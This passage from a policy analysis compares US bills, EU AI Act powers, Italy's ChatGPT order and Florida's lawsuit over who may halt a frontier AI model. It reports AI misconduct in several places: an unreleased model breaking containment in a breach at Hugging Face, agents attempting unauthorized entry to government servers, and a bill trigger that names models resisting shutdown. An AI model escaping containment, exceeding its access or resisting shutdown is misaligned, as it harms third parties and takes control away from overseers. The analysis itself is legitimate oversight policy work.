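Other changes made the draft stricter. Cimino said Anthropic had responded to the summer's incidents by adding provisions that would let a court halt internal use of a model and require developers to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. Mowshowitz, otherwise a harsh critic, called the power over internal use a big improvement.

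Under the framework, Congress should displace state rules only if it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, it should displace them only for specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risks, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. The draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today. These subjects fit the framework's list reasonably well. The case that the draft is strong enough is much weaker, because it lacks several of the framework's remedies. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, concluded that by Anthropic's own June standard, the bill should not preempt state law at all.

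Anthropic has not explained why its draft requires a judge's prior approval. An obvious possible reason is its experience in June, when Commerce ordered it to cut off foreign users. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the order came two days after Anthropic's chief executive called for mandatory third-party testing. The journalist Kelsey Piper inferred from the draft that Anthropic is terrified of an executive branch that can stop it at will. Bullock was more sympathetic, and thought even someone who took safety seriously might weaken the shutdown power if they expected a president to use it against a company he disliked.

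### The three American bills compared

The table sets the draft beside the two bills that members of the House introduced in July.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | An incident outside testing, such as resisting shutdown, pursuing an unintended goal, or unintentionally causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a listed source |
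| Decider | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal district judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Proof | Preliminary determination at first, "adequate evidence" at the hearing, written finding for a final order | Determination that an incident occurred, with no stated standard | Detailed explanation of why no alternative would work, with no deference from the judge; no standard of proof reported |
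| Time to halt | Same day in an emergency | Same day | Whenever the judge rules; no deadline reported |
| Review | Internal hearing, then deferential court review, but only of a final order | Reconsideration within about a week; appeals court available at once | The judge examines the case before the halt |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No expiry date | Not reported |

The AEGIS draft and the FRONTIER Act use the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage. Both cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so a model dangerous enough for one bill would often be dangerous enough for the other. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

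The larger difference is that the AEGIS draft requires a judge to be convinced before the model is halted, while the FRONTIER Act requires only the Secretary to be. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge who reviews a final order months later asks whether the Secretary acted reasonably. Under the draft, the judge can reject the Secretary's view of the evidence even if it is reasonable. When experts disagree, the Secretary would usually win under the FRONTIER Act and could easily lose under the draft.

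Bullock also found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it gives the government almost no power to write detailed rules. Officials could therefore do little to update the law as models changed. He still called it "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with going further than other leading developers had.

### Whether the threshold is too high

Calvin thinks that the draft sets an "absurdly high bar" and that passing it would leave people less protected from catastrophe than they are now. Courts already apply some of the requirements he objects to. As Starbucks v. McKinney confirmed, agencies must meet the same test as other parties when they ask for an injunction, and judges always weigh the harm to the defendant.

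Calvin's complaint that the draft is one-sided is stronger. According to him, it tells the judge to consider the harms of restricting a model but lists no considerations on the other side. Under Winter, a judge weighs the harms on both sides. A judge applying the draft would presumably still consider the catastrophe, because the whole case would be about it, but the developer's lawyers would argue that Congress wanted the harms of restriction to count for more. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that tells the judge to weigh the size of the possible disaster and whether anyone could reverse it.

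The requirement to rule out every alternative is even more demanding. It protects users from a shutdown when blocking one kind of request would be enough. But an agency rarely knows a model well enough to prove that no milder step would work, and the developer can keep suggesting new ones. Requiring the developer to show that its proposed alternative works would be fairer, since the developer has the model and the engineers.

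The size of the harm attracted the most press attention. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not regulate a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. That is an overstatement, because the draft's testing and reporting duties would still apply, and so would liability for the deaths. But the government could not use the draft to halt such a model. The magazine is right that AI-powered fraud falls outside the draft's list of dangers.

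Cimino replied that the threshold came directly from California law. The figures did come from SB 53, which uses them to define a catastrophic risk, as the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack show. But SB 53 is a reporting law, and its definition doesn't require the risk to be imminent, so it is a precedent for the figures but not for the test that Commerce would have to pass.

The damage thresholds are also not obviously right for a halt. Suppose a model is almost certain to cause $900 million of damage next month, and halting it for that month would cost $200 million. The halt would be worthwhile, but neither the AEGIS draft nor the FRONTIER Act would allow it. Both would allow the government to act on a much less likely disaster of $2 billion, provided the risk was imminent. Still, a fixed minimum keeps officials from using an emergency power on ordinary product defects, which other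 laws can address. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the thresholds.

Critics also distrust the draft because Anthropic wrote it. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the law would apply to its own drafter, and Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic has an unusually direct interest in requiring a judge's approval, since Commerce shut it down without one. That interest is a good reason to check each clause for favours to the company, but it doesn't make the argument for a judge wrong, because any developer that angered an administration would need the same protection, and so would its customers.

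Mowshowitz accepts that officials might abuse the power to halt a model, or the threat of using it. He still wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court soon afterwards, because some AI disasters would be permanent. That is close to the provisional remedy in Anthropic's June framework, so the two sides are closer on this point than they sound.

### Whether other federal powers would survive

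Cimino said the halt process "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". Yet CNA reports that the draft explicitly prohibits any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. These statements are hard to reconcile for most of the government, because the ban would seem to apply if the Department of Homeland Security or the Treasury ordered a dangerous model offline under an existing security law. Cimino's statement doesn't cite any clause that preserves such powers.

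Export controls are a special case because the Commerce Department runs them, and Commerce is not an "other" department. The June letter also restricted access by foreign nationals instead of ordering a suspension, even though Anthropic had to turn its models off to comply. So Cimino may be right that Commerce could do the same again. However, Business Today describes the draft as forbidding Commerce officials to shut down a model unilaterally. A developer would surely argue that an export order that effectively shuts down a model breaks this rule.

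If the AEGIS Act leaves export controls intact, a Secretary who expected to lose in court could send another letter like the one in June, and requiring a judge's approval would protect developers very little. If it doesn't, the government would be replacing the only tool it has used to stop a model quickly with a slower one. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause deals with this more clearly, though not perfectly.

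### What states would lose

The draft's clause on state halts may be its most consequential preemption of state law. Calvin thinks it is meant to stop states from enforcing laws or court decrees that suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Mowshowitz noted that eight states were already asking a court to restrain OpenAI's testing of advanced models when the draft leaked. A clause like this might defeat such requests. The FRONTIER Act's limits on state law do not cover halt orders.

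Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, said the draft would make it even harder for a court to block a dangerous model. That seems correct for a state attorney general in a state court, but it is more doubtful for the federal government. The Commerce Department has no statute today that lets it ask a judge to halt a model because it is dangerous, and the draft would create one. Whether the country would be safer depends on who is more likely to act, state attorneys general or the Commerce Department. A Commerce Secretary who disliked regulation might never file a request.

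Cimino said the draft preserves state common law on liability and leaves states free to protect children and whistleblowers. This is compatible with Calvin's reading, because someone injured by a model could still sue for damages even if no state judge could order the developer to switch it off.

Anthropic plans to revise the language on preemption. Cimino wants it to say more clearly that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in "regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model". But a state's power to require that capacity doesn't necessarily let it order a shutdown. The revision won't answer Calvin's main objection unless it also restores state courts' power to order a halt.

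### The July breach under both triggers

The AEGIS draft and the FRONTIER Act could treat the July break-in at Hugging Face differently. Both bills cover cyberattacks, loss of control and internal use, so the breach is a type of danger that both address.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that no incident the leading developers had recently disclosed had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But the AEGIS trigger, like the FRONTIER Act's, concerns the risk of future harm. Mowshowitz is therefore too quick to say that a breach like this would not trigger anything under the draft's thresholds. According to Cimino, the developer would at least have to report it, because a model had broken containment and reached outside systems.

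Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could have halted OpenAI's unreleased model on 21 July, the day the company disclosed its role, and kept it off until 4 September without any judge ruling on whether the model was dangerous.

Under the AEGIS draft, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that a catastrophic escape was imminent and that nothing short of a halt would prevent it. OpenAI had a strong answer, because it had deliberately made the models more willing to carry out hacking tasks for the test and could promise to stop doing that or to isolate the test computers better. The Secretary could have replied that OpenAI had presumably thought the original environment was secure too. The judge would probably have wanted to hear from experts and might well have refused a halt in the meantime.

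There was a reasonable case for a short halt, because on 21 July nobody outside OpenAI could be sure why its safeguards had failed or whether the repairs would hold. The case for a 45-day halt was much weaker. A provisional order lasting a few days, with a judge reviewing the evidence at the end, would have suited the situation better than the procedure in either bill.

### The Senate negotiations

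While Anthropic was preparing its draft, three senators were negotiating their own bill: John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess. Interest revived in September after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI might kill everyone. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that people following the talks saw the senators' bill as the only one with a chance before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it within a week.

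The Senate negotiators published no text of their bill, but aides described it to Reuters. Developers would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. It seems the government could act before a court reviewed its decision, but the senators were still debating how much power it should have. The bill would also override some state laws.

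Under another proposal in the talks, the Commerce Secretary could have asked developers to show that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could have sent government auditors to test their products, according to CNA's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. An agency with those powers would depend much less on an evaluator that the developer had chosen and paid. It could also present its own test results to a judge, which would make a court-first law more workable.

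By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz said the senators lacked bipartisan agreement and his committee could not take up a bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The report appeared on 29 September, which is also the date on Anthropic's draft.

In October, Punchbowl News reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put on hold a bill the three senators had been close to proposing. According to a summary in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, unnamed sources said the company had pushed for public disclosure of risks and had objected to giving Commerce an "ongoing injunction power". The phrase could mean a permanent power to seek injunctions or a power to keep one in force indefinitely. Anthropic's own draft would let Commerce seek a court order whenever the trigger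 was met, so the objection makes more sense if it concerned how long an order could last. An open-ended halt is a reasonable concern, but an expiry date with renewals, like the FRONTIER Act's, would address it.

One company's objections probably do not fully explain the delay. Cruz had blamed a lack of agreement between the parties, and President Trump had suggested in mid-September that he would not sign new AI rules because existing powers were adequate.

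Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, announced her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on the same day a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Easier lawsuits would give developers more reason to be careful but would not stop a model before it caused harm.

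### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to Lau and colleagues. Thune will lose control of the Senate's schedule in January, and Cantwell is in line to take over Cruz's committee. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, is one of its chairs.

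The result weakens the case for accepting a compromise now. Mowshowitz argued in October that the weeks between the election and the new Congress were the last chance for a Republican majority to pass broad preemption in exchange for modest federal rules, and that supporters of stronger rules should wait. Democrats have been more protective of state AI laws, and Lori Trahan's plan to keep stricter state laws in force under the FRONTIER Act suggests the party is moving further in that direction.

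By early December, lawmakers had not agreed on the main parts of a federal law. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and off switches among the leading proposals, and describes state preemption as unresolved. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, was more optimistic than a year earlier. Purser saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress.

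Passing a halt power over the President's objection would be difficult. Senate Democrats would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill, it would still need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. A bill that requires a judge's approval before a halt might attract more Republicans than one that lets an agency act first, because those who distrust regulators may be more comfortable with a judge. But Trump could prefer the FRONTIER Act's approach because it would let his own Commerce Secretary decide.

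## European orders against AI providers, from ChatGPT in Italy to the AI Act

While Congress debates who should be able to halt an AI model, European regulators already have that power. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there about a day later. No judge approved the order. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to restrict or recall AI models across the EU, also without a judge's approval. By early December it had announced no such measure.

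### The order that took ChatGPT offline in Italy

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT suffered a data breach involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to the Italian news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, signed an urgent order alone. He relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The president may act alone only in urgent cases, and his order would have lapsed if the four-member board had not confirmed it within a month, according to Il Foglio (2023). The board confirmed it on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

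Besides the breach, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no clear legal basis for training its models on so much of it. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) also lists the concerns that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it offered the service only to people over 13.

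An official could confirm most of this by reading OpenAI's privacy policy and opening an account. The Garante acted on a suspected breach of privacy law, so it didn't have to forecast a disaster or understand how the model worked. It is less clear that the case was urgent. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and most of the alleged violations dated from its launch. In a message reproduced by Benedetto (2023), the Italian lawyer Carlo Blengino complained that the order did not explain why the president couldn't wait for the board.

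The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and OpenAI had 20 days to reply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Formally, the Garante had restricted the use of data rather than banned ChatGPT. But ChatGPT cannot answer without processing what the user types, so OpenAI had to block everyone in Italy. Similarly, in June 2026, an order about foreign users of Fable 5 ended access for Americans too.

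The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ChatGPT block began, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, which may explain part of the recovery.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions. Most were due by 30 April, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, let people object to that use, offer ways to correct or erase false information, and ask users their age. It also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after blocking it.

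The published conditions gave OpenAI a clear way to end the halt, which Commerce never gave Anthropic. They also benefited the public somewhat, though users can easily lie about their age, and a privacy notice would not have prevented the March breach. Like Anthropic, OpenAI negotiated instead of challenging the halt in court, so no judge ruled on whether the emergency was real.

### The fine and the Rome judgment

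The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called it the first GDPR fine over generative AI. The Garante found that OpenAI had not reported the March breach to it, had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, and had not run the required media campaign. It also found violations on transparency and age checks, and ordered a new six-month campaign.

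OpenAI sued in Rome, which automatically suspended the new campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, provided that OpenAI supplied a guarantee for the full amount. The guarantee lets the state collect the fine if it wins. A guarantee would not work for a halt order, because it would not prevent a dangerous model from doing harm while the judge decides.

The court annulled the Garante's decision on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU deals with one lead authority, in the country where that office is. Ireland's authority recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had opened its case. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before then. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), rejects this argument and holds that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland.

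The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, whose analysis PPC Land summarizes, point out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had violated the GDPR. Three years after the halt, nobody outside the Garante had ruled on the evidence behind it. The subtitle of the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), "One Fine, Zero Survivors", sums up the European record.

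The judgment doesn't imply that the 2023 halt was unlawful. OpenAI had no recognized EU office then, so any national authority could act within its own country. To halt ChatGPT today, the Garante would have to go through Ireland's data protection authority or use the GDPR's urgency procedure, which limits a national order to three months.

The Garante used the same power against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on 30 January 2025. Two days earlier, it had asked what data the company collected and where the data were stored. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The order could restrict DeepSeek's app, but the company had already published the weights of its main model, so people in Italy could legally run it on their own computers.

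### The Commission's powers over AI models

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers dangers that privacy law doesn't, such as a model that handles personal data properly but is good at designing pathogens. Its strictest duties for general-purpose AI models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

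Developers, which the Act calls providers, have had to meet their duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office does most of the enforcement work.

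The Commission can take these steps without a court's approval:

| Step | What it requires | What the provider is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group | No hearing |
| Information request (Article 91) | A need for the information to assess compliance | The legal basis, the purpose and a deadline |
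| Evaluation (Article 92) | Too little information to assess compliance, or an investigation of systemic risk | The reasons for a request for access |
| Order to reduce a risk (Article 93) | An evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern of systemic risk | At least 10 working days to respond, unless the case is urgent |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | At least 10 working days to respond, unless the case is urgent |
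| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent infringement, or a refusal to cooperate | Preliminary findings and at least 21 days to answer them |

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. Under the Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can warn the AI Office about a model on reasonable suspicion, which is a low standard of proof. But the Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members to vote for an alert, which is at least 31 experts if all 60 seats are filled. The Commission can also begin any of the later steps on its own initiative, without waiting for an alert.

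Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can request information from a provider without any evidence of danger. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. *Article 92* also permits an evaluation to investigate systemic risk, even if the provider appears to be complying.

When evaluating a model, the Commission can demand access to the source code. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) add access to the weights, the computers that host the model, and anything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were testing. The technology trade association CCIA Europe (2026) objects in a submission that this weakens security, because a provider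 could no longer trace who had used its model. The concern is fair, and the final rules let the Commission require this only as far as necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of an evaluation.

The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests information, access or a measure. These talks are optional for the Office, so a provider can't delay a measure by demanding them. If a provider offers during the talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

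### Which measures need a "serious and substantiated concern"

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to reduce a model's risks only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", but it may ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model whenever this is "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Commission needs an evaluation that raised serious concern before it can request a milder measure, such as adding a filter, but not before it requests the harshest ones.

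The literal reading fits the text best, but the Commission would be unwise to rely on it alone. EU law requires public bodies to choose the least burdensome measure that will work. If the Commission took a model off the market on evidence too weak to justify a filter, the provider would have a strong case in court.

Even where the phrase applies, it is easier to satisfy than one might expect from the American bills' triggers. It concerns the quality of the evidence about a risk, and the Act does not require the harm to be imminent or to cause a minimum number of deaths. A 2% chance of a long blackout could qualify if the evaluation supported that figure.

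The Act is weaker when a provider ignores the Commission. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The invented developer in the worked example loses about $6.7 million a day during a halt. If the whole loss were the developer's own revenue, it would earn about $2.4 billion a year, and the maximum fine would be about $73 million, or 11 days' revenue. The American bills set penalties for each day of defiance, whereas Article 101 mentions periodic payments but sets no rate for them. Still, large companies with other business in Europe will seldom defy the Commission openly.

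A restriction also applies only to the EU market, so the provider could keep selling the model in the United States and using it internally. A restriction would not have stopped the unreleased OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach. The Commission could argue that the breach revealed weaknesses in the models OpenAI sells in Europe, but that would be a case against those models and not the one behind the breach.

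### Emergency measures and the right to be heard

The Commission must normally give the provider at least 10 working days to respond before imposing a measure. This requirement comes from an older EU product-safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) applies it to AI providers. The Commission can act first in an urgent case, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. It must state the exact grounds for every measure. Neither law defines "promptly" or sets an expiry date for a halt.

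The procedural rules also let the Commission keep a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings for a fine, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight suggests one. The measure resembles a provisional order but has no time limit.

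CCIA Europe argues that the emergency power is unlawful because the Commission created it in secondary rules, which cannot go beyond the Act. It asked the Commission to remove the power or, failing that, to add a right to be heard and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission kept the power but lengthened the minimum time for answering preliminary findings from 14 to 21 days. The association had wanted at least four weeks.

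The part of the objection about hearings seems weak, because Article 94 gives providers the right to be heard anyway. The part about legal authority is more serious, because the Act authorizes the Commission to write rules for evaluations and for proceedings on fines, and an emergency halt is neither. But a provider might gain little by winning this point, since the Commission could still restrict its model under Article 93.

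A provider that faces a fine gets more protection than one that faces a halt. It can submit up to 50 pages of argument, plus annexes of evidence, and see the documents behind the preliminary findings. Outside lawyers and experts can usually see the rest of the file without redactions, though not the Commission's internal documents. If the Commission has halted a model in an emergency, the provider may have to respond knowing only the stated grounds, because the rules don't give access to the file before the preliminary findings.

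### Review by the EU courts

A provider has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a measure, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges check whether the Commission followed the procedure, got the facts right and avoided a manifest error in its assessment. They don't substitute their own judgment for the Commission's on complex technical matters. Article 101 also lets the Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

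An older case suggests how much evidence the judges would want. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in animal feed, because it might make bacteria resistant to related drugs that people need. Its manufacturer argued that the danger was unproven, but the court upheld the ban in Pfizer Animal Health v Council (2002). It held that the EU could act before the reality and seriousness of a risk were fully apparent, but not on a purely hypothetical risk without scientific support. Applied to AI, that rule would let the Commission act on worrying test results, but probably not on a general theory that advanced models are dangerous.

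Suing doesn't suspend a measure. The provider has to ask for a suspension separately and meet three conditions:

- Its case against the measure must be at least arguable.
- It must urgently need a suspension to avoid serious and irreparable harm to itself.
- Its interest in a suspension must outweigh the public interest in keeping the measure in force.

These conditions resemble those in Winter, except that the developer, not the agency, has to meet them. Irreparable harm is difficult for a developer to show because the EU courts usually treat lost money as reparable unless it threatens the company's survival. A start-up with one model might be able to show such a threat, but Google or OpenAI probably couldn't by pointing to lost sales alone.

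A court can refuse to suspend a legal duty even if the company shows that it would suffer irreparable harm. In September 2023 the president of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish an archive of its advertisements, almost three months after the company had applied. The Court of Justice reversed that decision in March 2024. It accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in the law. Judges who reason this way about an advertising archive are unlikely to be more generous to the provider of a model that the Commission considers dangerous.

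The president of the General Court can suspend a measure within days, before the Commission has replied, so a provider with an obviously strong case has some protection. Without a suspension, a wrongful halt could last for years. Pfizer asked for a suspension and was refused, and the final judgment came more than three years later.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, says the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were not as simple as the title suggests.

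According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety and security, including independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though they reportedly included some of the most advanced developers. It sent a second set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, asking how they complied with copyright law.

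On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. When a journalist asked about recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents, he said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. The warning did not start a recall, but Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised one in connection with specific incidents.

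The Commission was also still building secure environments where it could test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these are ready, it must rely more on outside experts and the providers' own results.

On 11 October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab48 says the answers concern safety, but Mondaq links the number to the copyright requests. Mondaq's account is more plausible because few companies build models advanced enough for the strictest safety duties. A request does not by itself show that a company broke the rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control.

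### Whether acting without a judge has been fast

One official signed the Italian order ten days after the breach, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT about a day later. The Garante could act this quickly partly because it didn't need a judge's approval and partly because the trigger for the order was simple. Even if it had needed approval, it could have shown a judge OpenAI's privacy policy and perhaps received an answer within a few days.

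The Commission has been much slower. By 2 December, 100 days after Mätzler's date for the first requests, it had not publicly moved beyond asking questions. This may be partly because it did not need to hurry, since there is no public evidence that a model on sale in Europe posed an urgent danger. The law also caused some of the delay. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, 12 days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

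Courts cannot have caused the rest of the delay, because the Commission has not yet reached a step that would need a judge's approval under a court-first law. It has had to collect documents, analyze them and build the capacity to run its own tests. An American agency would need time for the same work, whether or not a judge then had to approve the halt. Congress could shorten that work more by giving an agency European-style access to models before an emergency than by removing the judge.

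The Commission could probably move faster if a provider reported a serious incident. Providers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents, and if a provider admitted to poor safeguards in its report, that might be enough for a *prima facie* finding of an infringement. The Commission could then keep the model off the European market before finishing an evaluation. It has not yet tried this, so nobody knows whether it would take days or months.

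## State attorneys general asking courts to restrain AI developers

European regulators can restrict an AI model without asking a judge, but a US state attorney general normally has to sue. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. He relied on general consumer-protection and nuisance law because he had no powers designed for AI. No ruling appeared to be public by early December.

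### What Florida alleged in June

Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* counts ten claims, including four for unfair or deceptive trade practices and two for negligence. The others include strict liability for a defective product, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

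The main statute is the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It is unfair if it offends established public policy and is immoral, oppressive or substantially injurious to consumers. Both tests concern what a company has done, so the state doesn't have to predict a disaster.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's advertisements with evidence that ChatGPT is neither safe nor reliable. It cites an international study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers on world events contained errors, and former employees who said OpenAI put product launches ahead of safety. It also cites suicides and shootings by people who had used ChatGPT. Florida prosecutors had earlier reviewed the chat logs of the man accused of killing two people and wounding six at Florida State University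 in April 2025.

The statute allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The state says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court counted one violation per user, a million users would mean penalties of up to $10 billion.

In its June lawsuit, Florida apparently didn't ask the court to stop OpenAI from building models. The requests listed in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy group EPIC, concern children's data, safety claims and findings that OpenAI broke the law.

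### What Florida asked for in September

On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, Florida's equivalent of a preliminary injunction. He requested six orders, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The first would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval. The other five concern ChatGPT: its use by minors in Florida, data from children under 13, claims that it is safe, claims that it has human attributes, and features that prolong conversations.

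Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's new evidence was mostly about loss of control. He cited the Hugging Face breach and unauthorized attempts by OpenAI's agents to enter Australian and U.S. government servers. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) reported that he also quoted Paul Christiano, who said on joining OpenAI's board that month that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Altman had called for the industry to slow down, so Uthmeier told the court that the defendants had "publicly endorsed" the order he wanted, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

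This is better evidence than most agencies would have in an emergency, because much of it comes from OpenAI. But Altman's support for an industry-wide slowdown isn't an admission that a Florida court should stop only his company.

### What Florida has to prove

Florida's test for a temporary injunction resembles the federal one in Winter, so Uthmeier would normally have to show a substantial likelihood of winning and irreparable harm without the order. However, Florida appeals courts have presumed irreparable harm when a government enforces its power to protect public health and safety, as in Ware v. Polk County (2005). If the judge applied that presumption, Uthmeier could avoid having to prove irreparable harm, the hardest requirement to meet when a disaster is possible but unlikely.

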